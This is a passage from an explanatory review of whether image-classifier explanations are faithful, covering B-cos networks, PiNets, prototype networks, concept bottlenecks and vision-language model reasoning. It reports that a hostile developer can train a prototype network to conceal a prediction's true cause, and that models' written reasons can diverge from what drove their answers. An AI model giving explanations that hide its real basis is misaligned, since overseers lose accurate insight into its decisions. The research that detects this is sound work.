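Measurements on real networks mostly show a modest loss of faithfulness. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that its smoothing method, MeTFA, slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations by the usual tests but clearly raised it by robust versions of those tests, which the paper itself introduced. SmoothGrad's low faithfulness in the tests by Kiourti and colleagues suggests that the loss can be larger.

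However, some instability is a sign of unfaithfulness. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) considers the worst infidelity score among pictures close to the original. If the explanation changes much more between these pictures than the classifier does, the size of that gap sets a minimum for the worst score. Reducing this excess instability can then also make the explanation more faithful.

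The max classifier fits both accounts. Its response to very small changes flips between the two similar pictures just as its gradient does, so smoothing has no excess instability to remove. This is why the gradient had the better infidelity score in the first test. The evenly split map scored better in the second test because the classifier's response to blacking out a whole pixel is nearly the same at both pictures, which makes the gradient's flip excess instability.

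## Are explanations built into the classifier more faithful?

Retraining and smoothing both start with an ordinary network and try to improve its heatmap. Another option is to design the classifier so that the explanation is a step in computing the label. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions in areas such as medicine and criminal justice should rely on such models instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations.

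### Rudin's argument and the problem with pictures

Rudin starts from the fact that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful. If a simple explanation model agrees with a black box 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. A user who doesn't know which ones are wrong can't trust any of them.

This argument works best against methods like LIME, which fit a second model to approximate the classifier. It applies less well to gradient maps, which can be exactly right about the classifier's local sensitivity. Rudin's objection that a heatmap doesn't show how the classifier uses the highlighted region fits them better. In one of Rudin's examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

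Rudin calls the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate a myth, especially for tables of data with meaningful columns. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences did equally well on data from one Florida county. Rudin also argues that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is probably interpretable, but concedes that finding it can be computationally hard and usually takes experts in the subject.

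Interpretability is harder to achieve for images, where a short rule about three pixels would be useless. Rudin acknowledges that computer vision has no clear definition of "interpretable", and suggests copying how experts explain an image to one another, by pointing to its parts and saying why they matter. Designs differ in which parts of this explanation they make exact.

### Networks that compute a sum over pixels

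Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, changed the basic unit of the network. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written $\hat w$, and multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input:

$$\hat w \cdot x \;\times\; |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}$$

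With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. With $B = 2$, the usual choice, the output is large only if the input resembles the weights. It never exceeds the length of the input, and equals that length only if the input and weights point in the same direction. Training the network to give high scores to the correct class therefore pushes the weights to resemble patterns typical of that class.

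For any one picture, the cosine factor is just a number, so it can be absorbed into the weights. Each layer then multiplies its input $a_j$ by a matrix $W_j(a_j)$, and the whole network of $L$ layers multiplies the picture by the product of these matrices:

$$f(x) = W_L(a_L)\cdots W_2(a_2)\,W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

The score of class $c$ is $\sum_i W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$, where each term is the contribution of one pixel value. The contributions add up exactly to the score because Böhle and colleagues removed the biases, which are constants that ordinary networks add and that can't be attributed to any pixel. Their transformers still add a code for each patch's position, so in those models the pixel contributions don't add up to the full score.

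They also store every colour value together with its opposite, so a black pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). A black ball can then contribute to the score, which it can't in gradient times input.

### An exact sum is not the effect of removing a pixel

The matrix $W(x)$ changes with the picture. *SIC* (2025), which proposes a related classifier, defends the faithfulness of B-cos explanations by showing that they satisfy several formal requirements, but it holds the picture's own matrix fixed to do so. A single unit with $B = 2$ and weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) shows what that leaves out. For the input (0.6, 0.8, 0.75), the weighted sum is 1 and the cosine is 0.8, so the output is 0.8:

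| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0.288 | 0.512 | 0 |
| Output after setting this value to zero | 0.37 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The contributions sum to 0.8, as expected. But as with Integrated Gradients, a pixel's contribution isn't the effect of removing it. The third value contributes zero, yet removing it raises the output by 25%, because it was increasing the angle between the input and the weights. Removing the second value lowers the output by 0.67, which is more than its contribution.

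Exact sums aren't unique to B-cos networks either. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks of connected data points, notes that ReLU networks can be rewritten similarly, but that their weights generally don't resemble the relevant patterns. In the extreme case of the max classifier, gradient times input gives an exact sum for both nearly identical pictures, yet moves all the credit from one pixel to the other. The useful property of B-cos networks is therefore the resemblance between weights and patterns, which training encourages but doesn't guarantee.

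Researchers test explanations with grids of nine photographs from different classes, measuring how much of the positive contribution to a class falls on the photograph of that class. A map that spread the contribution evenly would score 11 percent. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 percent for the exact weights of an ordinary ResNet-18 and 87 percent for a B-cos version. A map that only traces outlines is less likely to do well on this test than on the pointing game, because every photograph in the grid has outlines. But the test can't show whether a map highlights a cow or the grass around it, since both are in the same photograph.

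### What the design costs in accuracy

Böhle and colleagues' simplest network classified 91.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 91.2 percent for a ResNet-20. Raising $B$ from 1.25 to 2.5 in a larger version improved localisation but lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 92.4 percent. *B-cos Networks* (2022), which introduced the design, had already reported mostly small losses in accuracy on ImageNet.

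Training a large network from scratch can be very expensive, so Arya and colleagues looked for a way to convert existing ones. They set $B$ to 2, deleted the biases and continued training. On average, the converted networks matched the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch in about a fifth of the training time. These are some of their ImageNet accuracies, in percent:

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos |
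|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, improved training | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| Small transformer (ViT-Ti) | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Large transformer (ViT-L) | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

Most of these networks lose little accuracy when converted, which supports Rudin. The gains after conversion may come partly from the additional training, which the ordinary networks didn't get. The ResNet-50 in the second row, which had reached 80.9 percent through longer training on more varied pictures, lost 3.6 points. Böhle and colleagues got above 80 percent with their strongest B-cos models, some of which they trained for 600 passes through the data instead of 90, so a longer conversion might recover some of the loss.

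As with adversarial training, the converted network's explanations don't apply to the original. But a hospital could replace its classifier with a converted version and lose little or no accuracy.

### Coefficients that can hide the decision

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that a B-cos network multiplies by the picture at the start and that its sum appears only after collapsing all the later layers. In their own design, PiNets, the sum is the last step. One part of the network summarises the picture, a second part (the decoder) turns the summary into a coefficient $\pi_i(x)$ for each pixel, and the score is

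$$\hat y = a + b\sum_i \pi_i(x)\,x_i$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned constants. The contributions add up, apart from the constant $a$, because the network computes the score by adding them. They call such models pseudo-linear, since every picture gets its own linear formula.

The coefficients still come from a black box, so they may not show what led to the decision. Suppose the first part has already computed that the sum should be 5 for a picture with 100 pixels, each with the value 0.5. The decoder can give every pixel a coefficient of 0.1, or give ten pixels in a corner a coefficient of 1 and the rest 0. Both sets of coefficients give a sum of exactly 5.

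Lobet and Chiaromonte trained networks called PiNets to tell whether small artificial pictures contained a triangle among squares and circles. With a very simple decoder, the PiNets classified accurately, but their coefficients located the triangles hardly better than chance. A decoder that builds up the map of coefficients gradually, with filters that keep neighbouring pixels together, located them much better. Showing the network the true outlines for 25 of its 800 training pictures made the maps almost perfect.

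Most PiNets beat Grad-CAM on the raw maps. After the researchers tuned a cut-off for each method, only PiNets with extra help, such as averaging ten networks, matched Grad-CAM. Both comparisons measure overlap with the triangle. The triangle determines the label here, but a network could in principle recognise it from only one corner.

PiNets took about twice as long to train as the ordinary networks. Their accuracy was similar on the triangle task, but that task is far too easy to show how much accuracy PiNets would lose on ordinary photographs.

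### Prototypes that match only inside the network

Prototype networks follow Rudin's suggestion more literally. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which Rudin co-wrote, introduced ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures:

1. An ordinary network turns the picture into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers $z_k$ in each cell.
2. The classifier compares every cell with each stored prototype $p$, a list of the same length, and keeps the best match.
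3. The class score is a weighted sum of these matches.
4. Near the end of training, each prototype moves to the closest cell from a training picture of its class, so that people can look at the corresponding patch.

The similarity of a cell and a prototype depends only on the distance between their numbers:

$$\log\frac{\lVert z_k - p\rVert + 1}{\lVert z_k - p\rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite. The class score is by design a weighted sum of these similarities, but two patches with similar numbers may not look alike to a person, or may not be similar for the reason a person would guess. According to Rudin, the prototype networks built so far were about as accurate as the networks they came from, while *This Looks Like That* reports some gap to the best classifiers of the time.

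In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both directions of the match on photographs of 200 bird species. In the first experiment, they changed pixel values by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. A prototype of a bird's head had matched the head in the new photograph, but after the change it matched the bird's stomach even more strongly. The label stayed correct in every case. Heatmaps of ordinary networks can move in the same way, but here the change affects a quantity that the classifier itself uses.

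The second experiment needed no attack. The training photographs of half the species were saved as low-quality JPEG files, which a camera or website could do by accident. The network then found strong matches in compressed test photographs of those species. On the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to people, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell too. The network had learned to use traces of compression as a shortcut. A user would have seen a bird's head next to a similar head, with no sign that compression was part of the match. As with blur and tint, a patch shows where the evidence is but not which property of the image matters.

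Adversarial training and more varied training images made the prototypes more stable but less accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues see their results as a reason for caution, but they don't dispute that prototypes are often useful.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, went further with ProtoViT, a newer prototype network built on transformers. They replaced each of its bird prototypes with the closest-matching patch from a collection of car photographs, and then trained the network briefly to adapt. These are the accuracies on bird species, in percent:

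| Underlying transformer | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.7 |

The best of these networks lost only 1.5 points while explaining its classifications of birds by their resemblance to parts of cars. In one case, the main reason for recognising a least auklet, a small seabird, was that its eye resembled a headlight.

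The explanation has some basis, because the network does use the similarity to the headlight in its calculation, and an eye and a headlight are both round and shiny. But the same numbers could have come with a picture of another bird's eye, and a reader would then have concluded that the network recognises eyes. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias, because people see a likeness between two patches that the network may not be using. Their swap shows that high accuracy is no evidence that prototypes mean what they appear to mean, though it was deliberate and so doesn't show how often ordinary training produces misleading prototypes. They also showed that a hostile developer can train a prototype network to conceal the true cause of a prediction.

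More recent designs put a prototype layer on top of a large vision model that someone else has trained. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) keep that model frozen and train only about a million parameters above it. They report competitive accuracy and better scores than earlier designs on several interpretability measures. The layer takes little compute to train, but the model beneath it remains a black box.

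### Concept scores with room for other information

A concept bottleneck replaces the prototypes with named properties. An ordinary network first estimates scores for concepts such as "red wing" or "hooked beak", and a single layer of weights then computes the label from those scores alone. The training pictures need labels for the concepts as well as for the classes. Users can see which concepts raised a label's score. In a medical classifier, a doctor who disagrees with a concept's score can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

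Baniecki and Biecek consider concept bottlenecks harder to manipulate than prototypes, because people have fixed the meaning of each concept in advance. They see more risk in recent versions that generate the concepts and their labels automatically, a change that made the design practical for datasets as large as ImageNet. They list them among the designs whose developers claim about the same accuracy as ordinary networks.

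The guarantee is that the label depends on nothing except the concept scores. The scores, however, are decimal numbers, and a decimal number has room for more than a yes or no. Suppose two species both have red wings, and one lives by water and the other in forests. The network could learn to give "red wing" a score of 0.9 when the background is water and 0.8 when it is forest. The last layer can then compute

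$$20 \times (\text{red wing} - 0.85)$$

which is 1 for the first species and −1 for the second. The explanation for both birds is a confident "red wing", but the background decided between them.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before the last layer would expose this trick, because both birds would then get the same result. If accuracy collapses after rounding, the scores carried more information than whether the concept was present, though this may only have been the degree to which it was present. Rounding can't detect whether a network recognises "red wing" from the wrong evidence, such as the kind of tree on which red-winged birds usually sit. Testing for that would require editing the wing and checking whether the concept score changes accordingly.

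### Reasons that a vision-language model writes

A vision-language model can name the bird in a photograph and explain that it has a red wing patch. Although the same network writes both the label and the explanation, nothing in its design forces the explanation to describe how it chose the label. Even if the model writes its reasoning first, it can still base the label directly on the picture rather than on the written steps. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found inconsistencies between a model's written reasoning and its final answer.

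The main tests come from research on text. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) describes one that inserts a word into the input, then checks whether the predicted class changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. The test has to include edits that don't change the class, because otherwise an explanation that mentions everything would pass. For example, suppose 40 of 100 edits change the class, and the explanations mention 30 of these. If they also mention 45 of the other 60, the rate is 75 percent for both groups, and the explanations carry no information about which edits changed the class. If they mention only 6 of the other 60, the correlation between changing the class and being mentioned is 0.66.

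*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs, and reports that language models' explanations of their own answers do. For a picture, the observer might have to predict the label after someone recolours a bird's wing. This test is close to what people want from an explanation, but an explanation can improve predictions on average while leaving out something important. A sensible description of how to recognise a blackbird would help predict most of a model's answers, even if it didn't mention that a watermark sometimes overrides them.

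Gong and colleagues used the model's internals to split the score of each generated word into direct contributions from parts of the picture, and traced how those contributions pass through the written reasoning to the answer. They then trained the model with a reward for keeping the contributions inside a box that a person had drawn around the relevant region. They describe the resulting reasoning as more faithful, but overlap with a hand-drawn box measures plausibility. In the garment experiments, this kind of training seemed to change the heatmap more than it changed which parts of the picture the network relied on.

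Tracing only the direct contributions can also miss the evidence. In one example from Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, the relevant part of the picture was a police officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st along the single strongest route through the reasoning, and 2nd when they added up all the routes. If $W$ holds the direct contributions between all pairs of words and patches, and $\gamma$ sets how much longer routes count, the total is

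$$\gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

A patch might contribute 0.02 to the answer directly and 0.5 to each of three words, which each contribute 0.1 to the answer. With $\gamma = 1$, the patch gets 0.02 + 3 × (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.17.

Yuan and colleagues also found that existing methods rank words far above picture patches. When a model correctly counted two dogs, two of these methods put no part of the picture among the ten most important inputs. To correct the balance, they hid the picture, the text and both, and measured the drop $D$ in the log-probability of the response. The picture's share of the credit is its Shapley value:

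$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_{\text{picture}} + D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{text}}\big)$$

If the drops are 6 for the picture, 2 for the text and 10 for both, the picture gets 7 of the 10 points. Across six sets of visual questions, the complete method beat seven others on deletion and insertion tests. It finds the inputs a response depends on but doesn't check whether the written reason names them. Still, a share near zero for the picture would be strong evidence against any reason that cites a red wing. An ordinary heatmap would be a weaker check, because Babadi and Karimipour could steer CLIP's maps towards a chosen target without changing its predictions.

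Both studies used questions about pictures, many of them about charts or mathematics, rather than asking for one label for a photograph. The source tag from the horse photographs would make a simple test for classification. Researchers could train a model on pictures with the tag, paste the tag onto photographs of other things, and record which labels change. They could then count how often the written reasons mention the tag when it changed the label and when it didn't.
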